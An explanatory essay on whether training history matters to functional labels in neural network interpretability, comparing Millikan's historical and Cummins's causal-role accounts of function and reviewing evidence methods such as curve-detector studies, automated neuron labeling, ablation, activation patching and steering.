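# Does training history help explain what parts of a neural network do?

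## Two meanings of "function" and how they apply to neural networks

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers. A training process, rather than a programmer, determines their values. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers do after training. Any part of a network that researchers can single out is a component. They study components and give them names such as "curve detector", "induction head" and "deception feature". These names are functional labels, which describe what a component does or what it is for.

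What something does can differ from what it is for. One example is neuron 3b:379 in InceptionV1, a network whose developers trained it to sort images into categories. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) reports that this neuron responds strongly to curves at one orientation and less and less as the curve turns away from it. Color, brightness and texture have little effect on its response. Together with nine similar neurons in the same layer, it covers roughly the full circle of orientations, and the researchers called all ten curve detectors.

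Calling neuron 3b:379 a "curve detector" leaves open both what it does now, in the finished network, and what training shaped it to do. Nobody trained it to find curves. Training scored InceptionV1 only on its final categories, and *Curve Detectors* says that "somehow curve detectors fell out of gradient descent". The same paper splits "this neuron detects curves" into separate claims: that curves themselves cause the firing, that many kinds of curve do so, that the neuron has no important second role, and that the family of curve detectors covers all orientations. All of these claims concern the finished network. But many philosophers think that a biologist who calls the heart a pump is often also making a claim about the past.

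### Weights, training and the parts researchers name

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes on a number, its activation, which changes from one input to the next. To compute it, the program multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

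Nearly all neural networks use weighted sums, but some replace the cut-off at zero with another rule. For 3b:379, the total before the cut-off averages about −200, so the neuron usually outputs zero. It fires in about 11 percent of cases. Activations are the values neurons produce for a particular input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training is over.

Training begins with weights that are more or less random. The program runs the network on examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. This method, called gradient descent, changes each weight w to w − η(∂L/∂w), where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats the step many times. The weights feeding 3b:379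 moved as they did because the moves lowered the loss on image classification. But the formula has no term for curves, and we can't tell from it alone whether responding to curves was the means of lowering the loss or a by-product of that means. It is a further question whether this process is a kind of selection, as natural selection is.

Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A series of checkpoints resembles a fossil record, with the large advantage that researchers can run the network as it was at each checkpoint.

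*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that applies philosophy of cognitive science to interpretability, collects passages in which well-known papers use "feature" sometimes for something inside the network and sometimes for a property of the image. Philosophers call the first the vehicle, which carries a message, and the second the content, which is the message itself. Here, "feature" means a property of the input or of the model's own processing that researchers take some part of the network to encode. For example, a curve at a certain tilt is a feature, and neuron 3b:379 is a component that encodes it.

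Components need not be single neurons. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, or vector, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of neurons, and some directions have a clearer meaning than any neuron in the mixture. To find them, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum with few active terms:

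x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is present for the input x, which is zero for most directions. Researchers label each direction by looking at which inputs make fᵢ large. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the early layers of the same network and found more curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron study had missed. A direction found this way depends on two training runs, one that shaped the activations and another that picked out the direction. Anyone who says what "training" shaped it for should specify which run they mean.

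A circuit is a group of components and the weights connecting them that together carry out a computation. *Curve Circuits* (2021), the follow-up to the curve detector study, worked out the curve-finding algorithm from InceptionV1's weights and then set the weights of a small network by hand to do the same thing. Over a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons respond much as the trained ones do, even though training did not produce them.

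### Function as the effect that selection favored

Hearts regularly pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about what distinguishes the two. According to *Rethinking Biological Functions*, two kinds of answer have dominated the literature since the 1980s, one of which appeals to history.

Larry Wright proposed an early version of this theory in a 1973 article, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judges to have decisively changed the direction of the debate. For Wright, the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains two problems with this formula. First, a heart that cannot pump does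 not have pumping as a result, so it seems to lose the very function a doctor would cite to explain what is wrong with it. Second, the formula counts too many effects as functions. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip conducts the current and persists because it does, so conducting electricity counts as the function of his grip. Wright conceded this point and in 2010 added that the effect must be a "virtue", which in the case of natural selection means an adaptive effect.

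Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defines function entirely by history. An item can have a function F, which she calls a proper function, in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier items that did F, and exist partly because they did. Or it may be the product of another device that has F as its function and normally achieves F by making things like it. Tools and deliberate actions get their functions in this second way. A heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which helped keep their owners alive long enough to leave descendants with hearts. Millikan denies that her account overlaps with Wright's, objecting that his "because" is not the ordinary causal "because" of history. Later writers still often group the two accounts together, since both look to how the item came to be there.

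Millikan's essay *Biofunctions* uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between "selection" and "selection for" to explain why the heart's function is pumping and not thumping. Every ancestor that survived with a pumping heart also had a thumping one, so selection preserved both effects. But there was selection for pumping alone, because only pumping made the difference between surviving and dying. To count as the function, an effect must also have given organisms with the trait an advantage over actual competitors without it, since no organism can lose out for lacking a trait that all of them have.

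An effect picked out this way is a historical function, which philosophers usually call an "etiological function", from the Greek for cause. Two complications also apply to networks. First, Millikan thinks an organ never has a single function, because selection favors whole chains of effects: the heart contracts, which moves blood, which feeds tissue. Similarly, a neuron might respond to curves, which helps later layers respond to circles, which helps the network recognize a clock. Someone labeling the neuron has to decide which of these effects to call its function. Second, the effects that selection favors can change over time. The ancestors of penguins and emus had forelimbs that selection favored for flight, but nobody now says that a flipper is for flying. Some philosophers, including Godfrey-Smith, therefore tie function to recent selection only. A recent-history function is the effect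 that explains why selection recently kept an item, whatever first produced it.

Historical accounts of function don't depend on genes. Their defenders have extended them to conditioning and other forms of learning. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) lists both natural selection and learning with feedback as sources of functions.

### Function as contribution to a system

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) began from a different problem, how scientists explain the abilities of complicated systems. He uses an assembly line as the model. The line can produce a car or a radio because each worker and machine can do a simpler task, and because the tasks happen in a certain order. We explain the line's ability by breaking it down into the abilities of its workers and machines. A worker's function on the line is whichever of the worker's many abilities this explanation mentions.

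Philosophers call a component's present role in a system its causal-role function, or Cummins function. Relative to an analysis A of how a system s can do ψ, a part x of s has the function of doing φ if x can do φ in s and A adequately explains s's capacity to do ψ partly by appealing to x's capacity to do φ. For example, the heart has the function of pumping because it can pump, and this capacity helps explain how the circulatory system transports food and oxygen.

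Cummins's definition doesn't refer to history, so he needs another way to explain why thumping is not normally a function of the heart. He points out that no serious explanation of how blood carries oxygen includes the noise. If the question were instead how a steady heartbeat affects someone's state of mind, the explanation might well include the noise, and then the heart would function as a noise-maker. Someone could also analyze the body's "circulatory noise", in which the heart supplies the beat. Cummins grants that every statement in such an analysis is true but replies that it explains very little, because a noise made up of smaller noises hardly needs explaining. An analysis is worthwhile when it shows how simple parts, quite different in kind from the whole, produce something sophisticated through their organization. This is a matter of degree, which Cummins admits may disappoint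 philosophers.

A present role is always a role in something. Millikan points out that one can analyze a washing machine as a device for cleaning clothes, rattling the dishes or warming the room, and that it has determinate abilities only once somebody specifies the inputs and conditions. Likewise, a complete statement of a present role in a neural network is "3b:379 functions as a curve detector when InceptionV1 classifies natural images." "3b:379 is a curve detector" is at best shorthand for this, and it omits the inputs on which anyone has checked the claim.

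The two philosophers also disagree about whether an item's function explains why the item is there. Cummins says it does not, except in cases of deliberate design. If a slab of stone from a collapsing building landed upright on a mosaic, and local people told the time by its shadow for centuries, the slab would work as a sundial, but it would not be there because it casts a shadow. Millikan answers that hearts are different, because the pumping of ancestral hearts helped cause hearts to exist today. She seems right about this, although a heart's own pumping cannot explain why that heart is there.

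### The broken heart

The two accounts differ most visibly on failure. For Cummins, whatever functions as a pump "must be capable of pumping", so a heart too diseased to pump does not have that function. For Millikan, the diseased heart still has the function of pumping because its ancestry has not changed. Similarly, a can opener that cannot open cans and a deaf ear keep their functions. Rain clouds have a Cummins function in the water cycle because they help refill rivers, but they have no function in Millikan's sense, so a cloud that passes without raining has not malfunctioned.

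A doctor using only Cummins's definition can still observe that the heart has stopped pumping, that other hearts pump, and that the patient will die. But the definition doesn't imply that the heart is supposed to pump. Others have tried to account for this without appealing to history. Rubner's *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, for instance, defines function by what items of a type typically contribute, so an untypical item can fail to perform its function. The historical account is therefore not the only way to account for malfunction, but it does so directly, without an extra standard such as typicality.

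Suppose a company trains InceptionV1 further on a new task, and afterwards 3b:379 responds to patches of red instead of curves, and later layers make good use of that. People who agree on every activation and weight could still label the unit differently. Someone who labels present roles will call it a red detector. Someone who labels historical functions can call it a curve detector that has stopped working, unless the further training counts as a new round of selection, in which case its recent-history function may be to detect red. If the unit had instead fallen out of use, it would be a vestige, a leftover that was once useful during training.

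Everyday English partly reflects the difference between the two meanings. Millikan notes that we say the function *of* the heart is to pump, but that a rock functions *as* a paperweight. Her definition covers the first idiom, and she leaves the second to Cummins. People labeling parts of a network could similarly write "functions as" for a part's present role and "is for" only when they have evidence about training. Both idioms are acceptable. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan calls the dispute over the single right analysis of function "quite pointless" and complains that other writers keep setting her against Cummins.

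### What the frog's eye tells the frog's tongue about

Labels such as "curve detector" assign a job to part of a network, and they also imply that its activation is *about* something and could therefore be wrong. Psychology and neuroscience rely on such states all the time, but Shea remarks that there is surprisingly no agreed answer to what makes an inner state about one thing and not another.

The standard example is a frog, which shoots out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving, usually a fly. If the frog shoots at a pellet instead, it seems natural to say that some state in its visual system, just before the tongue moved, mistakenly represented a fly. The simplest theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, can't account for this mistake. The pellet caused the state, so the state means "fly or pellet" and the frog made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of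 Philosophy describes this as a general difficulty, because on this theory anything that might count as an error becomes part of what the state represents.

According to teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function, usually its historical function. Millikan's version starts with the state's consumer, the system that uses it, which in the frog is the prey-catching system. In the past, that system helped frogs survive only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the state represents frog food. When the state occurs and there is no food, it misrepresents the world. Defenders of the view think history makes this kind of error possible because past occasions settle what the state represents, so a pellet that triggers it today does not change its content.

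How often errors occur doesn't matter either. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) imagines vervet monkeys so cautious that clouds and airplanes set off most of their "eagle" calls. He argues that the call still means "eagle" because looking up benefits a monkey only when there is an eagle. If the same is true of networks, a researcher could list everything that makes a neuron fire, find that most of it is not curves, and still not have refuted the label "curve detector".

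Papineau also allows the consumer to be another part of the same perceptual system. An edge detector represents edges because the mechanism that builds up whole objects uses its output in ways that suit edges. For 3b:379, the consumers would be neurons in later layers, and the question would be what had to be in the image for their use of its output to lower the loss.

People who agree on the history can still disagree about the content, however. Some teleosemanticists object that Millikan's approach fits badly with the science of vision, which holds that the brain registers visible surface properties before hidden ones such as being nutritious. If the frog's state represents only something small, dark and moving, the frog makes no error when it responds to a pellet. The same disagreement can arise over a curve neuron, since "curve" and "edge of a round object" could both describe what was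 there when its activity was useful.

### History as evidence and history as what makes a function

People who say that training history matters to functional labels may mean that history is *evidence* about what a component does. Or they may mean that history is what *makes* something a function, so that a component with a different past would have a different function or none. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, and much confusion comes from switching between the two.

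A researcher who agrees with Cummins that a part's function is its present role can still use training history as evidence. If the checkpoints show that a neuron began to respond to curves just as the network improved at recognizing wheels, she has a reason to suspect that the neuron helps recognize wheels in the finished network. This evidence is useful, but it carries no weight against a clear test showing that the neuron does something else.

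What a part does now can also be evidence about its history. William Harvey wrote in 1616 that the heart's chief function is to transmit and pump the blood, a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*. Harvey knew nothing of natural selection, and several philosophers, including Wright, have taken this as evidence against any definition of function that includes it. Millikan replies that she is not describing what people have in mind when they use the word. Her definition is meant to resemble the chemist's account of water as H₂O, which was true long before anybody knew it. On her view, present structure and behavior are excellent signs of function but do not define it, just as turning litmus paper red is an excellent sign of an acid but is not what makes something an acid. She accepts the awkward consequence that an exact double of a person,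 assembled by pure accident, would have a heart with no function.

Millikan regards the sign as infallible in practice for living things, because nothing as intricate as a heart has ever appeared without the right kind of history. There is less reason for that confidence with neural networks, because people copy weights, edit them, and occasionally write them by hand, as with the artificial curve neurons. On her account, those neurons may still have a function, since somebody made them for a purpose, but that function does not come from gradient descent, and we could not tell this from their responses alone.

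The two claims lead to different conclusions when the records disagree. For example, checkpoints might indicate that a component detects curves, while tests on the finished network indicate that it detects red. Someone who treats history only as evidence would conclude that the checkpoints were misleading and label the component "red". If history instead gives a component its function, the mismatch shows that the component no longer does what it is for.

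## What a feature label claims, and how to test a component's present role

Someone who calls neuron 3b:379 a curve detector may mean that it responds to curves, that later parts of the network use that response, that training shaped it to respond to curves, or that it represents curves. These claims are easy to confuse because the same label fits all four. Each needs its own evidence, because even strong evidence for one can leave another unresolved.

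### Four claims in one label

| Claim | What it means for 3b:379 | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Curves make the neuron fire, and little else does | Activations on many inputs, including inputs that researchers altered or drew themselves |
| Use | Later neurons rely on its activity as a sign of curves | The weights leading out of the neuron, and experiments that change its activity |
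| History | Training strengthened or kept the neuron because it responded to curves | Checkpoints, and experiments on training itself |
| Representation | The neuron's activity stands for curves | Depends on the theory of representation: most theories ask for use, and some for history |

The claims grow stronger down the table, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. A neuron could respond to curves even if all its outgoing weights were zero, in which case nothing would use the response. A vestige may have a history of selection for detecting curves but no present use. A neuron with weights set by hand can be useful without any history of training.

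The word "represents" causes the most trouble because researchers use it in several senses. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into three. In the loosest sense, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense requires that the information be useful for the system's goals, or that it come in a format that later stages could read. Researchers often test the format with a linear decoder, a weighted sum of activations fitted to recover the property. The strictest sense requires that the system actually use the state. Suppose a person watches a cloud of moving dots and judges which way the cloud drifts. Many states in the person's nervous system carry information about the direction of particular dots, and all of it could help, but perhaps only some of those states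 influence the judgment. In the strictest sense, only those represent the direction of motion. Baker and colleagues don't rank the senses, since each suits a different kind of research. They add that some philosophers and neuroscientists also want proof that a history of selection supported the state's causal role, which would make a claim about the state's history part of the claim that it represents something.

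Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, does without history. He gives four conditions that are together enough for a state R of a system S to represent a feature z. R must carry information about z, and S must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable S to behave in ways that suit z even when circumstances change a little. And R must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. The information condition is mathematically very weak:

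I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) > 0

Here H(R) is the entropy of R, which measures how surprising its values are on average, and H(R | z) measures how surprising they still are, on average, to someone who knows z. Almost any two connected things pass this test, so the other conditions are needed to rule out most cases that aren't representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because people use the map to navigate and their navigation has nothing to do with ink.

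A researcher could show from the finished network alone that 3b:379 represents curves if Yetman's conditions are right, but not if Millikan's theory is. Yetman also rejects a condition that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023, that a representation must at least be capable of misrepresenting. He imagines a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who stays on the highways would do as well with this map as with a perfect one, so success doesn't always depend on accuracy. It is less clear that the example counts against Harding's condition, which requires only that error be possible, since the map is wrong about most of the city.

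### The evidence for curve detectors

The case for the curve neurons in InceptionV1 is unusually thorough, which makes it a good place to check which of the four claims researchers try to support. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, offer seven arguments:

1. Feature visualization. A program adjusts an image step by step so that the neuron fires as strongly as possible, and the result is reliably a curve. Everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the link between curves and firing is causal.
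2. Dataset examples. The photographs that excite the neuron most, from the ImageNet collection, contain curves at the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain imperfect or tilted ones.
3. Synthetic stimuli. The neuron fires for drawn curves near its preferred orientation, over a range of curvatures and backgrounds, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
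4. Rotation. As the researchers turn a photograph, one curve neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts.
5. Incoming weights. The weights that lead into the neuron from earlier line and curve detectors spell out a procedure for finding curves.
6. Downstream use. The neurons that draw on its output respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and they draw on it in the way one would expect.
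7. A handwritten circuit. *Curve Circuits* built similar neurons by hand from the same procedure.

Each argument makes up for weaknesses in the others. Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so photographs alone can't rule out that it is a clock detector. It also fires for a drawn curve with no clock, which removes that doubt. Feature visualization produces only the most exciting image, so it doesn't show what weaker firing means. To find out, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for about 55 percent of the neuron's output, weighted by how often each strength of firing occurs. That is less than the label suggests, although closer inspection revealed faint curves in many of the images the researcher had classified as something else.

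Nearly all of this evidence supports the response claim, but only the evidence about downstream use bears directly on the use claim. Olah and colleagues don't rule out that the neurons also respond to stimuli other than curves, but they conclude that any such stimuli must be rare or have weaker effects.

None of the seven arguments is about training history, but two bear on it indirectly. The photographs resemble the training images, so they show what the neuron was doing by the end of training, under the conditions that shaped it. And if later neurons use curves to detect circles, a response to curves could have lowered the loss. But the finished network would look the same if the response had first appeared as a by-product of something else and later layers had then adapted to it.

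One detail of the curve neurons did lead the researchers to ask about history. The neurons fire slightly more when short lines meet the curve at right angles, as spokes meet the rim of a wheel. This response may help because many curves in photographs have such lines or because it lets later layers detect fur, or it may be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. In that case, training kept the response to short lines only because it came along with the response to curves, much as natural selection kept the heart's thump. The researchers did not favor any of these explanations. Their seven arguments could not have settled the question, because all seven describe the finished network.

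The curve neurons are also a favorable case. The same network contains a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them could connect any of 25 pairs of meanings. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that single neurons represent human concepts at all. He counts a part of a model as representing a concept if it is active when the concept applies and if removing or altering the part changes what the concept contributes to the prediction. He concludes from the literature that the neurons people name after concepts often meet the activity condition only weakly and don't meet the removal condition.

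### Do laboratories appeal to training?

Judging by the published methods, when an AI company announces a "curve detector" or a "deception feature", the label seems to describe what the component does in the finished network, not what training made it for. *Zoom In*, by six OpenAI researchers, argues from the finished network throughout. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a long review with contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, says that a description of a component's functional role can give the cause of its activation, or what happens after it activates, "or – preferably – both". This report calls the first "response" and the second "use". The component's origin is not part of the description.

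This two-part description is close to Cummins's account of function, but it leaves out the capacity of the whole network, such as recognizing wheels, that the component's effects help explain. A description of the component's present role has to include that capacity as well as the effects.

Calling research "mechanistic" doesn't imply that it considers training history either. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four senses of the word. The narrowest describes research that finds causal mechanisms leading from a network's input through its internal activations to its output. The broadest technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The other two senses are cultural, and apply to the work of a particular community or to the whole field. A paper could be mechanistic in all four senses without discussing training.

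Researchers do sometimes invoke training history when they explain why a component exists. Olah and colleagues ask why certain neurons are "useful to the network". They also write that circuits spread a feature over many neurons "presumably to pack more features into the limited number of neurons". This states a purpose and suggests that training favored the arrangement because it saves space, though "presumably" indicates that they had not tested this. A reader can reasonably take a label as a claim about what a component responds to, and sometimes about how the network uses it, but should look for separate evidence before taking it as a claim about training.

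### Automated labels and their scores

The researchers who studied the curve neurons expected the work to take a week, and it took months. Language models have far too many components for that. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore gave the job of labeling to GPT-4 and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which calls this the dominant framework for automated labeling, describes the procedure. It runs roughly as follows:

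1. A program runs the network on ordinary text and records the neuron's activation at each token, which is a word or a piece of one. It then selects five excerpts of 64 tokens on which the neuron fired most strongly.
2. The program sets negative activations to zero and rescales the others to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
3. GPT-4 reads the excerpts with these numbers and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
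4. A language model that sees the description, but not the activations, predicts a number for each token.
5. The program compares predicted with actual activations and reports their correlation as the label's score.

For predictions pᵢ and actual activations aᵢ, with means p̄ and ā, the score is

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

Suppose the text is "The old wheel circled back", the neuron's activations on its five words are 0, 0, 8, 10 and 2, and the description is "words about round shapes". A model working from that description might predict 0, 0, 10, 10 and 0. The score is then 100 / √(120 × 88), or about 0.97. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 real neurons, roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

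Later systems often score a description with a simpler task than predicting a number for every token. In detection scoring, a model is given the description and several texts and predicts which of them activate the component. Fuzzing marks particular words in each text, and the model classifies whether they fit the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a description of the "tight end" position in American football. The model should accept a text with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" and "men" marked. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which implements all three kinds of scoring, traces most of the variation in scores to choices in the pipeline. A label that scored 0.8 in one system may therefore be no better than one that scored 0.6 in another.

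All of these scores measure how well a description predicts activity, so they can support only the response claim. If someone cut every weight leading out of the neuron, its score on the same text would not change, because the calculation uses no information about later layers. It uses no information about training either. A high score doesn't show that the property in the description causes the firing, since the neuron may respond to something else that usually accompanies that property. Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their explanations were correlational, not mechanistic.

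The choice of examples can also mislead. A description based only on a neuron's strongest activations may leave out most of what the neuron does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that such descriptions are fragile and easy to manipulate. Sharkey and colleagues recount a study of the language model BERT in which people gave the same direction in activation space very different meanings, depending on which text collection the examples came from. Arbitrarily chosen directions often yield plausible descriptions too, and labels can score well even on random structure. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating any description as a hypothesis until it has made good predictions about the network's behavior, and complain that the field has too often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

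### Changing a component to see what depends on it

No amount of recording can establish that a system uses the activity recorded. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) explains that "use implies causality," and two parts of a system can rise and fall together because a third part drives both. Neuroscientists have dealt with this by intervening. For example, when they changed the activity of area MT in monkeys' brains, the monkeys' judgments about the direction of motion changed too. The same kind of experiment is much easier on a neural network, where researchers can set any activation to any value.

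The simplest intervention is ablation. The researcher sets one component's activation to zero, or to some other fixed value, and lets everything after it compute as normal. The rise in the loss measures how much the network depended on the component. The replacement value matters, because an unusual one may push later layers into behavior they never otherwise show. Zero is a natural choice for 3b:379, which is usually silent. But when the image contains a clear curve, later layers might hardly ever have received a silent 3b:379 alongside active neighbors.

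Activation patching takes the replacement value from another run of the same network. Sharkey and colleagues use the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher saves a component's activation from the Italy prompt and writes it into the run on the France prompt. If the output moves from "Paris" toward "Rome", the component carries information that differs between the prompts and affects the output. The test can't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city, so its results depend on the choice of prompts. To test whether later layers use 3b:379 as a sign of curves, one could take two images that differ only in whether an edge bends, and patch the neuron's activation from one into the run on the other.

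In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to a layer's activations h, giving h + αv, and observes how the output changes as α grows. For example, the model might become more polite or refuse more requests.

The use claim requires more than a change in output. Yetman points out that someone can use a map to soak up spilled milk without using its information about streets. Similarly, a network might do worse without a neuron only because the neuron supplied a steady background signal that later layers had adapted to. To show that the network uses 3b:379 *as a sign of curves*, researchers need to find that ablating it mainly harms performance on images where curves matter, such as wheels and clocks, and has little effect on the rest.

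### When ablation changes almost nothing

Suppose a small network sorts dogs from cats. It should output 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. Neuron a responds to curves and neuron b to the shape of the snout, and the output is b + 0.002a. Four test images give these results:

| Image | Neuron a | Neuron b | Correct output | Output as trained | Output with a set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with a ball | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.920 | 0.900 |
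| Cat with a ball | 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| Dog without a ball | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.902 | 0.900 |
| Cat without a ball | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.100 |

The correlation between neuron a and the presence of a curve (the ball) is 0.98, so the label "curve detector" would score very well. But removing the neuron raises the average squared error only from 0.00997 to 0.01000, about a third of one percent. The response claim is therefore true of neuron a, while the use claim is very nearly false, at least for this task and these images. If the network also had to sort balls from bricks, other parts of it might depend heavily on neuron a.

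An ablation can also change very little when the component is doing all the work. Imagine another network that should output 1 for a wheel and 0 otherwise. An earlier layer sends out a signal c, which is 1 if the image contains a curve and 0 if not. Neuron a copies the signal. Neuron b, one layer later, receives both c and a, and fires only if the curve signal is there and a is silent:

a = c

b = max(0, c − a)

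output = a + 0.9b

On a picture of a wheel, a is 1, b is 0 and the output is exactly right. Setting a to zero makes neuron b receive 1 − 0 and fire, which brings the output to 0.9, so the squared error rises only from 0 to 0.01. Setting b to zero instead changes nothing, because b is already 0. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. But if she sets a to zero and also holds b at its value from the normal run, the output falls to 0 and the error rises to 1.

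To test for this kind of compensation, researchers can ablate components together, or freeze later components at their normal values while ablating an earlier one. Testing all pairs soon becomes impractical, because ten curve neurons form 45 pairs, but the neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion. Freezing takes less compute. If b is free to respond, ablating a measures how well the network would perform without a. Freezing b isolates what a contributes when the network is working normally, which is the relevant result for a label that describes a's present role.

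### What an intervention licenses

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) try to state exactly which conclusions each kind of experiment supports. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl with three levels: association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (in this very case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence at one level doesn't justify a conclusion at a higher level.

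Their running example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict when it will refuse, researchers may say that they can decode refusal from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If overwriting those activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, they may claim that effect for the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new ways of tricking the chatbot. If the chatbot complied with one harmful prompt, showing that a certain change would have made it refuse supports a conclusion about that prompt only. In this scheme, automated labels rest on evidence of association.

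It is easy to confuse sufficiency with necessity when interpreting patching experiments. In the wheel network, writing a 1 into neuron a on a picture without curves makes the output 1, so activity in a is sufficient for the answer "wheel". It is not necessary, because b can take over. Joshi and colleagues warn that other pathways may often be able to produce the same behavior, and they endorse testing in both directions, by putting the activity into a run that lacks the behavior and taking it out of a run that has it. They also argue that a claim of necessity about a particular input has no definite meaning until someone says what else stays fixed. The wheel network supports this, since the error after removing a is 0.01 or 1 depending on whether b may respond. But they seem too pessimistic in calling counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice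 from the same starting point, but researchers can rerun a network on the same input as often as they like, so they can usually test a counterfactual claim directly once they have specified what stays fixed.

People often conclude too much from steering experiments. If adding a direction to a chatbot's activations makes it refuse, the experimenters have found a way to control refusal, but they haven't shown that the chatbot uses that direction when it refuses without steering. The direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and the added direction may act through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. The evidence would be stronger if the direction kept its effect across different kinds of prompt and didn't change unrelated behavior.

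Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the experiments behind them. The figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which they count as a strong causal claim but many researchers use more loosely. Joshi and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable results. Still, a reader who sees "this neuron encodes curves" in a paper has to check whether the experiment behind it was a correlation, an ablation or a patch.

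Even a complete set of interventions on the finished network would not test the claim about its training history. Two networks with identical weights give identical results under every ablation, patch and steering vector, whether gradient descent produced those weights or someone set them by hand.

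## How to find out what training selected a component for

Identical weights can result from different training histories, so evidence about a component's historical function has to come from the training run. But the idea of a historical function comes from biology, where it depends on natural selection. Gradient descent works differently, and one could reasonably doubt that it selects anything.

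### Does gradient descent select?

Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, and it spreads the traits of those that leave more descendants. A training run has only one network, which leaves no descendants. Gradient descent improves that network by adjusting its weights rather than by replacing it with another network.

Some philosophers have loosened the biological definition. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, defends a theory on which a trait's function is the activity that caused it, in the past, to persist or reproduce better than others in a population. Garson defines a population as individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. The neurons in a layer nearly meet this condition. If one neuron already detects curves well, a second curve detector would correct fewer mistakes, so the gradient pushes other neurons less strongly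 toward curves. But the outcompeted neurons usually come to respond to something else instead of disappearing, which is more like an animal changing its habits than dying out.

Developers also train several networks and keep the best, which is selection in the ordinary sense. But this selects among whole networks, so it is too coarse to explain why one neuron detects curves.

Each step of gradient descent depends on how slight changes to the weights would affect the loss, so it in effect compares the network with hypothetical networks whose weights are slightly different. This doesn't meet Millikan's requirement that a trait must have given its bearers an advantage over actual competitors. It is more like an archer correcting her aim after seeing where each arrow lands. She isn't competing with other archers, but she still stands the way she does because of how her stance affected her earlier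 shots.

Many historical theories of function, including Shea's, allow for learning of this kind, and Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* also appeals to "histories of learning or selection". A stricter theorist can require a population of rivals and conclude that most components have no historical function. We would still investigate training in the same way, but we would describe the results differently. Here, "selected for X" means that training produced or kept a component because it did X, whether or not it had rivals.

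### What must be true of a weight

Suppose a weight w connects an earlier unit, with activation x, to a neuron with activation a. On any example where the neuron fires, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · x

and the update uses the average of this over a batch of examples. The weight therefore grows if the earlier unit tends to be active on the same examples where more firing would lower the loss.

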